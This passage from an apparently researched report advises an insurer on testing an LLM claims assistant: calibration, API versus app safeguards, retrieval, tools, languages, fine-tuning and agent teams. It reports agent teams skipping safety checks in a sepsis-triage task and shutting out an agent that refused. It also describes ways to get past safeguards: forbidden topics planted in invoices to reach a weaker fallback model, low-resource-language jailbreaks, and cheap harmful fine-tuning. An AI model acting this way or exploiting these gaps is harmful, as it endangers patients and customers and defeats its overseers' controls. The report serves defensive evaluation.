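| Share of sent answers that are right | 96% | 75% |

The model distinguishes its right answers from its wrong ones equally well in both columns, but the hard set contains five times as many wrong answers, so five times as many pass the threshold. For 96% of the answers above the threshold to be right on the hard set too, the model would have to be highly confident in only about 17 of its 500 wrong answers, instead of 150. A developer that tested only easy questions could truthfully report the 96% figure, but an insurer whose customers ask about exclusions would get 75%.

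### What a closed-book test leaves out

The claims assistant will answer from policy wordings. It can fail because the search program finds the wrong passage, or because the model misreads the right one or adds a rule it learned elsewhere. A closed-book test covers none of these failures. Anthropic's behavioural audit includes a score for something closer to these failures, "input hallucination", which means inventing or materially misrepresenting the contents of files, tool outputs or earlier messages.

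A model that guesses freely in a closed-book test can still do relatively well with documents. GPT-5.6 Sol had a closed-book hallucination rate of 92% but came second on GDP.pdf, a test of 100 PDFs totalling 4,592 pages, where the evidence includes tables, footnotes and exclusions. It scored 28.2%, behind GPT-6 Astra at 33.2% and ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 at 26.2% (Artificial Analysis, 2026). An insurer that ruled out GPT-5.6 Sol because of the 92% would have rejected one of the best models on this test.

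The document scores look low partly because a task counts as passed only if the answer meets every criterion, and each task has about 13. A model that met each criterion 90% of the time, independently, would pass only about a quarter of the tasks. The insurer can't get a hallucination rate from the score either, because it doesn't distinguish an invented exclusion from a missed one.

Closed-book results are more relevant when the documents don't contain the answer. If the search finds nothing about flood cover, the model has to answer from memory or decline to answer, much as in AA-Omniscience. A model that often guessed on that benchmark is probably a bigger risk, although an instruction to answer only from the documents could change its behaviour.

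Questions about a company's own facts are also especially hard for a model to answer from memory. Kalai and colleagues show that a pretrained model's error rate on arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, should be at least roughly the share of those facts that appear exactly once in its training data. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model can be expected to get at least about 20% of all the birthdays wrong. The excess on one insurer's burst-pipe cover is similarly arbitrary and may not appear in the training data at all. Post-training can teach the model to abstain in such cases, but it can't supply the missing figure.

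### Recalibrating with the insurer's own cases

The insurer can learn what the model's confidence means in its own product by checking a few hundred answers:

1. Draw 400 questions at random from real conversations or a pilot. Run them through the complete assistant, with its documents and system prompt, and record the confidence of each answer.
2. Ask claims handlers to mark each answer right or wrong against the policy wording, without seeing the confidence.
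3. Use 300 of the cases to fit a curve that converts the model's confidence into an estimate of how often it is right.
4. Test the curve on the other 100 cases, and keep it only if it improves the Brier score.

A common choice of curve, from a method called Platt scaling, converts a stated confidence *p* into a corrected confidence *q*:

ln(*q*/(1 − *q*)) = *α* + *β* ln(*p*/(1 − *p*))

The insurer has to estimate only two numbers, so a few hundred cases can be enough. The first, *α*, shifts all the confidences up or down, and the second, *β*, spreads them out or pulls them towards the middle. If *α* is 0 and *β* is 0.6, a stated confidence of 90% becomes 79%, and a stated 99% becomes 94%.

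The insurer can also directly measure accuracy in the group it cares about most. Suppose the model gives at least 90% confidence on 200 of the 400 answers, and 160 of those are right. Accuracy in this group is 80%, with a 95% interval of roughly 74% to 85%. If the insurer wants 95% of unchecked answers to be right, it needs a higher confidence threshold or a human check on this group.

Confirming a very low error rate requires checking more cases. By the rule of three, handlers would have to check about 300 answers sent straight to customers, and find no errors, to support a claim that fewer than 1% of all such answers are wrong.

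Recalibration changes the confidence scores attached to answers but not their ranking, so it can't help with a model that is equally confident about everything. If Polish makes up 5% of the traffic, a random sample of 400 conversations would contain only about 20 in Polish. The insurer should collect extra Polish cases, check them separately, and weight them by their real share of traffic in any overall figure.

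The insurer needs fresh cases whenever the developer updates the model, or when the insurer changes the system prompt or the search program. The calibration curve can also go out of date when customers ask different questions. After a flood, many more of them will ask about exclusions, and answers marked "90% sure" may be correct at a different rate than in the pilot.

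## Safeguards outside the model and who receives them

The insurer's customers will reach the model through the claims assistant, not the developer's own app. The developer's app has additional safeguards outside the model, and only some of these come with the API.

### The layers and where they apply

The system prompt in the developer's app can contain safety instructions, such as how to respond to someone in distress. The filters include classifiers, which are smaller programs trained to recognise forbidden topics. Some classifiers, called probes, read the model's internal activity instead of its text. Other checks look for hidden instructions in web pages and files that the model's tools retrieve. When a classifier flags a request, the system can block it or use fallback, which means passing the request to a different model. The developer may also review conversations afterwards, which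 can reveal misuse but happens too late to stop the user from reading the answer.

In June 2026, Anthropic described how Claude Fable 5's classifiers work in its apps and its main API. The classifiers cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, attempts to copy the model by training on its outputs, and attempts to build rival frontier models. In the apps, a flagged request goes automatically to the latest Opus model, and the user sees which model answered. The main API blocks the request and returns a reason. Customers can then write their own fallback code or opt in to Anthropic's.

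| Layer | Anthropic's own apps | API | The insurer's job |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Written by Anthropic, with safety instructions | None unless the customer writes one | Write it |
| Misuse classifiers | On | On | Handle blocked requests |
| Fallback to another model | Automatic | Off by default | Switch it on or build it |
| Checks on tool results | On in some products | Not guaranteed | Ask, and build its own if necessary |

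The last row matters most for uploaded invoices.

Anthropic also places some duties on customers. Its consumer app, claude.ai, is only for adults, and its usage policy requires businesses that serve minors to add further safeguards.

### Fable 5 and conversations about self-harm

A customer whose house has burned down may tell a claims assistant that they are in despair. Anthropic tested how its models handle long conversations about suicide and self-harm, with another model playing the user. The table gives the share of conversations in which each model responded appropriately throughout.

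| Model | API, no system prompt | claude.ai system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 58% (±14) | 96% (±6) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61% (±10) | 85% (±7) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74% (±9) | 82% (±8) |

The two columns rank the models in opposite orders. The exact order is uncertain because the margins of error are wide, and Fable 5's ±14 points suggests a test of only about 50 conversations. Still, a deployer that chose Fable 5 for its 96% might be getting the weakest of the three. Single-message tests showed almost no sign of this possible weakness. Fable 5 responded harmlessly to 99.34% of those messages, even without a system prompt.

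Anthropic's reviewers found several problems in the underlying model. It more often suggested substitutes for self-harm, advice that clinicians dispute, and named diagnoses that the user had not mentioned. It also sometimes endorsed a user's reluctance to seek professional help or agreed that self-harm was an effective way to cope. Before launch, Anthropic rewrote parts of the claude.ai system prompt to address all of these problems. The new prompt made the substitutes and diagnoses less frequent and partly reduced the endorsement of avoiding help. It did less to reduce agreement that self-harm is an effective way to cope, so some of that problem remains despite the 96% result. Anthropic is considering addressing it in training.

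API customers do not receive any of this text, and Anthropic encourages them to add comparable safeguards wherever users may be in distress. They also do not receive a smaller fix in the claude.ai prompt, which directs people with eating disorders to a working helpline. Without that instruction, the model may still name a helpline that has closed.

The claude.ai system prompt is public, so the insurer could copy the relevant passages. That would probably help, but the insurer couldn't assume it would get the 96% figure, because its assistant would combine those passages with pages of instructions about claims. The 58% figure doesn't describe the assistant either, since that test had no system prompt. The insurer's rate could fall between the two figures or outside them, and the insurer would have to test long conversations to find out.

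### The same tests with and without Anthropic's prompt

For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic published many of its results both ways:

| Test | API, no system prompt | claude.ai system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful single requests: harmless responses | 96.34% | 98.54% |
| Acceptable single requests: refusals | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Self-harm, single messages: harmless responses | 99.28% | 100% |
| Self-harm, long conversations: appropriate throughout | 69% (±9) | 90% (±9) |
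| Disordered eating, single messages: harmless responses | 96.89% | 99.67% |
| Child safety, long conversations: appropriate throughout | 86% (±4) | 99% (±2) |
| Election misuse, long conversations: appropriate throughout | 91% (±4) | 91% (±5) |

The share of harmful responses fell by 60%, from 3.66% to 1.46%, although the percentages in the first row look close. For disordered eating, the drop was about 90%. But claude.ai refused acceptable requests five times as often, though still fewer than one in 200 of them.

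The prompt made no difference to the election result. Anthropic had written specific instructions about self-harm and eating disorders, so a system prompt plausibly helps most where someone has seen a failure and written an instruction for it. The insurer can also write instructions for the failures it sees.

The two columns differ in reasoning as well as in the system prompt. On claude.ai, Opus 5 always reasons before it answers, while the API figures average results with reasoning on and off, so some of the improvement may come from the reasoning. An insurer that switches reasoning off to save money can't tell from the average how much worse its results would be. The Fable 5 comparison doesn't have this problem, because Anthropic tested that model with reasoning on in both columns.

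The claude.ai column doesn't reflect the full product either, because Anthropic ran these Opus 5 tests without the real-time probes and later monitoring that it uses in production. Its single-request tests covered seven languages, not including Polish.

### When another model answers

Opus 5 has classifiers too, and a flagged request either ends the conversation or goes to Opus 4.8. To check how this affects behaviour, Anthropic ran its automated audit on the complete system, with about 1,000 investigations per model. In this audit, one model probes another and a third scores the conversations.

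Several scores were slightly worse with the safeguards on, including the one for willingness to help with forbidden cyberattacks. Anthropic explains that when a request falls back from Opus 5, it goes to Opus 4.8, which behaves slightly worse on almost every measure. The complete system still scored better than earlier models on the cyberattack measure.

Anthropic argues that the complete system is still safer, because Opus 4.8 is less capable and its help is less useful to an attacker. The scores mostly reflect willingness to help, not how much damage the help could do. The argument is convincing for cyberattacks and weapons, where harm depends on skill, but much less so for the insurer's failures, because a weaker model can promise payment just as easily. In Anthropic's coding test, Opus 4.8 was also far easier to attack through hidden instructions. In principle, a dishonest garage could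 add a forbidden topic to an invoice to reach the older model.

The effect on a deployer depends on how often the classifiers flag messages. In a similar audit of Anthropic's Fable 5, more than half of the conversations fell back to Opus, but the investigators were trying to draw out misuse. A claims assistant should trigger the classifiers far less often. Suppose they flag one in 1,000 of the insurer's 20,000 monthly messages, perhaps because customers describe chemicals stored in a burnt garage. In Anthropic's app, Opus would answer those 20 messages. Under the API's default settings, they would go unanswered unless the insurer had planned for this. If the insurer opted in to fallback, a model it may never have tested would answer them. The API's response records the fallback, so the insurer could at least count and read these cases.

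Fallback also complicates capability scores. Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same model, but Mythos 5 has some safeguards lifted, and Anthropic gives it only to vetted partners. Fable 5 scores about as well as Mythos 5 except where its classifiers fire, and there it scores about as well as Opus 4.8. A biology company that read only the Mythos 5 scores would expect too much of Fable 5, the model it could buy.

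### ChatGPT compared with OpenAI's API

Some evidence comes from outside developers' own tests. In *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026) compared the ChatGPT website with OpenAI's API, using GPT-5.3 Instant for both. They took 198 questions from BBQ, a test of social bias, and 203 from SafetyBench, a broader safety test. They asked each question through each route three times with web search on and three times with it off, and collected 4,812 responses within a week.

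All the questions were multiple-choice. "Inconsistent" in the table means that the three attempts at a question did not all produce the same choice.

| Test | Accuracy, API | Accuracy, ChatGPT | Inconsistent, API | Inconsistent, ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ, no search | 81.9% | 79.1% | 13.1% | 14.7% |
| BBQ, search | 77.8% | 75.9% | 19.2% | 21.2% |
| SafetyBench, no search | 88.5% | 85.9% | 6.4% | 12.3% |
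| SafetyBench, search | 80.6% | 84.4% | 12.8% | 8.4% |

The accuracy gaps between the two routes were small, from 1.9 to 3.8 percentage points, and only the SafetyBench gaps were statistically significant. The API was more accurate on both tests with search off, but ChatGPT was more accurate on SafetyBench with search on.

Encarnación and colleagues describe ChatGPT's responses on SafetyBench without search as roughly half as likely to be correct as the API's. A buyer could easily misread that figure, which is a ratio of odds. The underlying accuracies are 85.9% for ChatGPT and 88.5% for the API.

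Web search lowered the API's SafetyBench score by 7.9 points, about twice the largest gap between the two routes. Search had little to add because these questions mostly supply what the model needs to answer them. The result doesn't show that search would hurt on questions about current facts.

The consistency results are harder to interpret. The two routes disagreed with each other only 1.14 to 1.30 times as often as the less consistent route disagreed with itself, so much of the disagreement would also appear if someone asked the same route twice. Across both tests, the routes did not differ significantly in consistency after correction for multiple comparisons.

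The model refused to answer only six times, across four questions, and it refused three of those questions just once in three attempts each. Encarnación and colleagues conclude that a guardrail is useless if users can get past it by asking again. That is a fair point about guardrails in general, but six refusals are far too few to compare refusals between the two routes.

The routes differed most in their sources. When search was on, they had only 4% of cited web addresses in common.

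These gaps are much smaller than the 38 points between Fable 5's two self-harm results, probably because the tests differ. A system prompt can do little to change answers to a multiple-choice question about bias, whereas Anthropic had written its prompt to fix the behaviour that its self-harm test measured. A small gap on one benchmark therefore doesn't show that the API and the product behave alike elsewhere. The audit also covered only one model from one company, with users logged out, and could not separate the effect of the system prompt from that of moderation or other parts of the website.

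### A dispute over election answers

In October 2026, the consulting firm Dewey Square Group tested seven chatbots for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, asking them how to vote in the US midterm elections. According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), 13.9% of the answers were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% had errors that could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline. Claude gave wrong or outdated answers one time in three, Microsoft's Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten.

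A nonprofit tested Claude partly through Anthropic's developer interface. Anthropic responded that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive as a result, and the nonprofit answered that it got comparable results on the web interface (McQue, 2026, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, NPR).

Both statements could be true if some safeguards were off but would have made little difference to these questions. If the web results were comparable, the missing safeguards don't explain Claude's error rate. Settling this would require asking the same questions through both routes in the same week and comparing the error rates.

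Meta raised a similar objection in 2024, when researchers and election officials tested five models. It called the findings "meaningless" because the test did not mirror how people normally use a chatbot (Fortune, 2024). That may be a reasonable defence of a consumer product, but it does not help a deployer, who builds on the API.

Anthropic's own election figures measure refusals of harmful requests and use of web search, not whether the models give accurate voting information, such as the right deadline. Opus 5 refused all 300 harmful election requests, with or without the claude.ai prompt. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic tested more than 600 prompts about the midterms and found that Claude Opus 4.7 searched the web for 92% of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 95%. So the models usually looked for current information when they had a search tool, but a deployer that doesn't provide one can't rely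 on even that.

### What has to accompany a figure

A self-harm result labelled only "Fable 5" could be 58% or 96%. Before the insurer can use a published failure rate, it needs to know:

- **The model that answered.** This includes the exact version, any fallback model, and whether the score counts a blocked request as a success, as a failure or not at all.
- **The system prompt.** The developer should publish the text, or state that there was none.
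- **The other safeguards.** For each classifier and each check on tool results, the insurer needs to know whether it was on, and whether API customers get it automatically, by opting in or not at all.
- **Tools and settings.** Web search, reasoning and temperature matter most here, and an average over several settings should come with the separate results.
- **The date.** Anthropic updates system prompts and classifiers on a different schedule from models, and it changed one of Fable 5's safeguards within two days of launch.

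If the developer's configuration differs from the insurer's, the insurer can ask for the same test with the API's default settings. Anthropic already publishes many of its results both ways, so it is reasonable to ask other developers to do the same. The insurer can then rerun a sample of the same conversations with its own system prompt to see how much its instructions change the result.

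## Retrieval, tools, long conversations, language and fine-tuning

The insurer chooses more than the system prompt. Its assistant searches policy wordings, calls tools, holds conversations of 40 messages and answers some customers in Polish. The insurer may also fine-tune the model or split the work among several agents. Each choice moves the assistant further from the configuration the developer tested.

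Researchers have measured these effects by running the same model with and without the change. Most of their experiments count how often a model complies with harmful requests, because benchmarks for that already exist. The experiments provide much less evidence about models inventing policy terms.

### Retrieval

Companies add retrieval to reduce hallucination. *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (An, Zhang and Dredze, 2025) tested whether retrieving trusted documents also makes a model safer, using eleven models and 5,592 harmful questions. Each model answered each question from memory, and then again with five Wikipedia paragraphs that a search program had picked for that question. The second prompt told the model to use only those paragraphs. Another model judged whether each answer was unsafe.

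Retrieval greatly increased unsafe answers for eight of the eleven models. Harmful paragraphs explain only a small part of the increase, since just 5.3% of the sets contained a harmful answer to the question. The table gives the share of unsafe answers for four of the models.

| Model | No documents | Safe documents | Unsafe documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% |
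| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% |
| Gemma-7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% |

Gemma's improvement with safe documents is misleading. It also declined 22% of harmless questions when it had documents, so it was simply bad at using them.

An and colleagues read a sample of the unsafe answers the model gave when it was supplied with safe documents. Sometimes the model put harmless information to harmful use, for example by using a passage about police tracking cars by GPS to advise on evading pursuit. In other cases it ignored the instruction to use only the documents and added harmful details from memory. An and colleagues suspect that safety training has less effect here because its examples look so unlike summarising sources, but they did not test this. Their comparison changed the instructions as well as the documents, so the documents may not account for the whole increase in unsafe answers.

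*RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) separated the possible causes by asking five small open models 346 harmful questions under four conditions: no documents, a document containing the answer, documents on the same topic that lacked the answer, and random harmless documents. An answer counted as unsafe if at least two of three judging models flagged it.

All five models gave unsafe answers most often when a document contained the answer. Qwen-2.5-7B, for example, answered 16% of the harmful questions correctly from memory and 83% when given a document containing the answer. Random documents made every model safer, partly because the models replied that they couldn't find the information. This is evidence against the idea that a longer input alone weakens safety training.

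When documents were on topic but lacked the answer, unsafe answers rose clearly for Qwen and slightly for Phi. For Gemma, Llama and Ministral, they stayed near the no-document level or fell below it. The finding that safe documents can produce unsafe answers therefore still holds for some models but not all. Neither experiment shows whether today's largest models have the problem. Indira Saravanan and Fraser left out commercial models because their questions would have violated the providers' terms of service.

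For most harmful requests, an insurer's policy wordings are like the random documents, which is reassuring. But a manual that teaches claims handlers to spot staged accidents contains much of the answer to a question about how to stage one, so the insurer should keep it out of the assistant's search index.

An and colleagues found that jailbreak prompts that worked on a model without retrieval failed once the model was given retrieved documents. A jailbreak success rate measured without retrieval could therefore be too high for the insurer's assistant, even though the rate for plain harmful requests could be too low.

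### Tools

*MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 multimodal models, which accept images as well as text, on harmful requests paired with pictures, such as a photograph of a pickpocket and a question about how to do the same. Each model answered once without tools and once with four tools it could choose to use: one that zooms in, one that labels objects, one that reads text in the image and one that runs code on it.

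With tools, all 11 models more often failed to refuse, on all three benchmarks. The failure rate rose by an average of 5.7 percentage points. It rose from 14.6% to 16.8% for GPT-5.4, from 20.8% to 25.5% for Claude Opus 4.7, and from 38.7% to 51.3% for GLM-5V-Turbo.

A model with tools needs a different prompt, so the prompt could have caused the difference in failure rate. To check this, Takehi and colleagues ran five commercial models with both a long, structured prompt and a minimal one. Tools raised the failure rate by 4.2 points with the structured prompt and 3.8 points with the minimal one. Changing the prompt's structure shifted the rate by at most 0.5 points.

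The content of the tools' output didn't seem to matter much either. When the researchers replaced the zoom tool with a fake one that returned the original picture, the failure rate stayed at about 34%. They also tested Gemini 3 Flash Agentic Vision, a commercial product with built-in image tools, in case their own software was causing the failures. It failed to refuse 48.2% of the time, compared with 33.1% for the ordinary Gemini 3 Flash.

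One proposed explanation for failures with tools is that tool results weaken the original request's influence on the model's answer. Among requests that a model had refused without tools, failures became more common as it made more tool calls. This is weak evidence, because a model that is going to comply anyway will probably call more tools. Stronger evidence comes from a second test, in which repeating the original request and picture just before the final answer lowered the failure rate by an average of 7.6%.

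This result is relevant because the insurer's customers upload photographs, but the insurer's tools look up claims and policies instead of inspecting images. The effect may well have the same direction with those tools, though its size may differ. Repeating the customer's request after the last tool call is easy enough to try.

### Conversations that reveal a task bit by bit

A customer rarely describes a claim in one message. They might ask whether water damage is covered, then mention that the washing machine leaked, and only later add that the house had been empty for six weeks, which may trigger an exclusion.

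*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) measured what this does to accuracy. The researchers took 600 tasks, such as writing code, querying a database or solving a maths problem, and split each one into small pieces of information. A model playing the user revealed at most one piece per message. They ran 15 models on both the original and split tasks, simulating more than 200,000 conversations in total.

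When tasks were split across messages, scores fell for every model on every task, by an average of 39%. Two messages were enough to cause a drop. Splitting lost little information, since models that got all the pieces in one message scored 95% as well as they did on the original wording.

Most of the loss came from inconsistency. The researchers ran each task ten times per model. Scores in the best runs fell by only 16%, but the gap between the best and worst runs on the same task more than doubled. Lowering the temperature to zero helped little. If an insurer tries a split question once and gets a good answer, the next customer may still get a bad one.

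The newest test in this line is Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, which used 627 split tasks and some much more recent models. All five models still did worse. On a scale of 0 to 100, the drops were:

| Model | Drop in score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 13.7 |
| Grok 4.5 | 16.4 |
| GPT-4o | 19.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 22.4 |

Even the newest models' scores fell, though by less than the others'. Grok had the best score on complete instructions but not the smallest drop, so a single-message benchmark would not have identified the steadiest model. Drops were relatively large for calling tools and querying databases, which make up much of a claims assistant's work, and smallest for summarising documents.

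Laban and colleagues attribute the failures to models answering too early, filling gaps with assumptions and then relying on their own earlier mistakes. Li and colleagues tested part of this explanation by replaying finished conversations with each of the model's earlier replies replaced by the word "Acknowledged", then having the model write the final answer again. The average score rose by only 2.7 points. Scores rose by 22 points on tool-calling tasks but fell by 13 on code, where the earlier replies presumably contained useful work. Deleting the model's past replies is therefore not a safe general fix.

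Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) offer a different explanation in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*: the model has the ability but misreads what the user wants. They use a second model to work out the user's intention before the main model acts, and report that this significantly reduces the drop in performance. The two explanations are compatible, since a model that misreads a request early on will also write a misleading reply.

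Restating the facts helps somewhat. GPT-4o scored 93 on complete instructions and 59 on split ones. Repeating all earlier facts with each new message raised the split score to 65, and a full recap at the end raised it to 77. The insurer can't know which message will be a customer's last, but it can have the assistant list the facts of the claim before saying anything about cover.

The length of a conversation can itself cause failures. *MIRAGE* (2026) tested how well models use evidence from earlier in a conversation as it grows. The leading commercial models were stable, but performance fell by 43% for the open model Qwen3-VL-30B and by 98% for the smaller Qwen3-VL-4B. Software often shortens a long conversation by replacing old messages with a summary. After that step, Qwen3-VL-4B partly recovered, but Qwen3-VL-30B kept getting worse. A developer can't give a general message count beyond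 which a model becomes unreliable.

### Languages other than English

Safety training relies heavily on English, and researchers have known for several years that translating a harmful request into a language with little online text can get past a model's refusals. *SomaliBench Eval* (2026) measures the gap in refusals between English and Somali in open-weight models, using requests with no attack added. *AfriGuard* (2026), using its baseline grader, found low refusal rates for unsafe prompts in most of the ten African languages it covers, and higher rates for the same prompts in English.

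Part of that gap may come from the grading. A second grader, built by the *AfriGuard* team, found more refusals in the African languages. *AfriGuard* suggests one reason is that this grader could read longer texts without cutting them off. An English-trained grader can make a model look worse or better than it is in another language, so a developer that reports a figure for Polish should explain how it checked the grader in Polish.

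Models can also become too cautious. *IndicSafe* (2026) tested South Asian languages and found that models gave safe responses more often in Hindi and Marathi than in Odia, Kannada or Punjabi. In Punjabi, one Mistral model refused 61.6% of harmless prompts. For the insurer, refusals to discuss ordinary problems such as a burst pipe may be more common than harmful answers such as instructions for making a weapon.

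*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) proposes that a model still internally represents a harmful request in a less common language as harmful, but fails to turn that into a refusal.

None of these tests included Polish, which has far more online text than Somali or Odia. The gap in Polish is probably smaller, but we can't tell from these results by how much. The tests also measure safety rather than correctness, which translated capability benchmarks measure.

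### Fine-tuning on harmless data

In 2023, Qi and colleagues showed that customers could undo a model's safety training through the developer's fine-tuning service. In a policy brief published through Stanford HAI (2024), they report that ten harmful training examples, costing less than $0.20, were enough to break the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo. Harmless training data also weakened the safeguards, though less. This result matters more to honest deployers, because they would not train on harmful examples.

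The most thorough recent evidence is Cao, Lyu and colleagues' (2026) *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*. They made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight open models, using five harmless datasets, and gave each version 288 harmful requests. They fine-tuned most versions with the light method, on only 1,600 examples.

The type of data made a large difference. Three of the datasets contained general instructions and helpful answers, and two contained narrow tasks (maths problems and medical exam questions). Seven of the models had 21 light fine-tunes on each dataset. The table counts the fine-tunes after which compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points.

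| Training data | Fine-tunes with a rise of 10 points or more | Median rise |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (general instructions) | 21 of 21 | 22 points |
| Dolly (general instructions) | 18 of 21 | 22 points |
| Code-Alpaca (coding instructions) | 15 of 21 | 15 points |
| GSM8K (maths problems) | 3 of 21 | small |
| MedQA (medical exam questions) | 0 of 21 | small |

All three large rises after maths training, of 23 to 35 points, were in one model, OLMo-2-13B. Retraining all of a model's parameters did more damage than the light method. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 0.7% of harmful requests before full fine-tuning on general instructions and 54% to 84% afterwards.

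Even repeating the same training can give a different result. Three runs that differed only in their random starting point varied by a median of 5 points in harmful compliance, and by as much as 26. Testing one fine-tuned version is therefore not enough to approve the next one.

Cao and colleagues also looked for the cause inside the models. On each original model, they trained a simple program to tell harmful requests from harmless ones by reading the model's internal activity, then applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. In all 138 versions, the program separated the two kinds as well as before when it read the activity at the end of the user's request. At the last step before the answer begins, harmful requests had shifted towards the harmless side, most of all in the versions that complied most. So the information that a request is harmful survives fine-tuning, but its link to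 refusal weakens. This resembles the proposed explanation for less common languages. The measurements show what information is present, not what the model uses, so the explanation is likely rather than proven.

Results for fine-tuned medical models are more mixed. In *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of Japanese medical conversations, the medical version of Qwen3-32B scored 4.85 for safety, while the original scored 6.40. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) found that a medical version of Qwen3-8B did worse than its base on every safety measure. But *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found that one medical model, UltraMedical, was consistently safer than its base, while three others were less safe. Whether fine-tuning appears to make a model more or less safe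 can also depend on the benchmark, as *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) found for a Llama model trained on maths.

An insurer that trains a model to sort claims into categories is training it on something close to the narrow tasks. If it trains the model on thousands of helpful replies to customers, its data will be more like the general instructions, and it should expect the model to refuse somewhat less often.

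Screening the data won't prevent this. In documentation from early 2025, Microsoft describes two checks on fine-tuning in its Azure cloud. One rejects training data with harmful content, and the other tests the finished model for harmful responses before the customer can deploy it. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) notes that harmless examples usually pass filters like the first, so only the second check could catch the damage that Cao and colleagues measured. The insurer should also run its own tests before and after fine-tuning, since Microsoft's test does not cover a rule against promising payment.

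Some deployers will no longer have this choice. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* guide states that the company is winding down its fine-tuning platform and has closed it to new users. Existing fine-tuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires their base models.

### Teams of agents

The insurer might divide the assistant's work, with one agent reading invoices, another checking the policy and a third writing to the customer. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, compared single agents with teams on 12 business tasks that created a conflict between profit and ethics. On average, teams did better on the business goals and worse on ethics. When one agent refused to take part, the others stopped emailing it and carried on, but refusals accounted for only about 22% of the ethics gap between teams and single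 agents for Claude Opus 4.1.

In a follow-up study, *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause. In one task, agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge cost $500. The agents' goals were to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and to keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient.

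The goals conflict by design. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95% means treating at least 27 people. Even with no unnecessary treatment, the average cost would be

(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100 = $1,445

Agents therefore had to choose between money and lives. The researchers compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model, and ran each set-up about 30 times. They repeated the comparison with a news recommender that had to weigh page views against misinformation. The table shows how far the team's safety score fell below the single agent's.

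| Model | Sepsis program | News recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 59 points | 3 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36 points | 12 to 17 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35 points | 12 to 17 points |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 points | 12 to 17 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1 point | 12 to 17 points |

Mythos Preview had the largest gap on one task and the smallest on the other. A developer that measured only the recommender could truthfully report that its most capable model works almost as safely in a team, but that report would badly mislead a hospital that relied on it.

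Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of group members to leave a problem to someone else. Agents in teams tested the finished program less often than single agents did, and when they found the harm, they tried to fix it less often. Averaged across models, the single agent's advantage was 24 points, but it shrank to 4 points after accounting for whether anyone had tested the program, found harm and attempted a fix.

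This is good evidence, but it has two weaknesses. The model that labelled these behaviours had access to each run's outcome, which could have influenced its labels, although it had to support them with quotes from the transcripts. On the recommender task, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model, Opus 4.7.

Having agents review each other's work didn't reliably help, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. In the most reliable fix, the manager wrote down the safety requirements before dividing the work, and made one programmer responsible for the safety of the whole program, with the power to change any file. This brought most teams close to the single agent's performance, though Opus 4.6 stayed 8 points behind on the recommender. In the insurer's case, one agent should check every outgoing message for promises of payment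 and have the authority to stop any message that contains one.

### Which warnings a developer can give in advance

Some of these changes had the same effect on every model tested, and others did not.

| The deployer's change | Models affected in the same direction | Size of the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Turning on image tools | 11 of 11 refused less | 2 to 13 points |
| Splitting a task over several messages | 19 of 19 became less accurate | Depends on the task |
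| Retrieving a document that contains the harmful answer | 5 of 5 gave more unsafe answers | Large, but varies by model |
| Fine-tuning on general instructions | 8 of 8 complied more with harmful requests | From about 2 points to more than 80 |
| Retrieving harmless documents on a related topic | Mixed | From a decrease to a clear increase |
| Fine-tuning on a narrow task | Mostly little change | One model rose by 23 to 35 points |
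| Using a less common language | Often fewer refusals of harmful requests, sometimes more of harmless ones | Depends on the language, model and grader |
| Using a team of agents | Worse on both software tasks, mixed on consulting tasks | 1 to 59 points |

For the first four rows, a developer can warn deployers of the direction of the change before it has tested their products. If the models were a random sample, a result of 11 out of 11 would still allow up to about 24% of similar models to behave differently, by the reasoning behind the rule of three. The evidence therefore supports a warning such as "expect fewer refusals when you turn on image tools, and test for it", but not a promised number.

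For the last four rows, a general warning would be wrong for some models and far too mild for others. A developer that wants to say something useful about Polish or agent teams has to test its model in that setting and publish the result with the test conditions.

These experiments mostly change one thing at a time, while the insurer will change several at once. Adding up the separate effects would give only a guess at the combined effect, because one change can cancel or magnify another. The insurer can measure the combined effect by testing the finished assistant, then remove one feature at a time to see which ones cause the failures.

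## How well benchmark scores predict performance on deployed tasks

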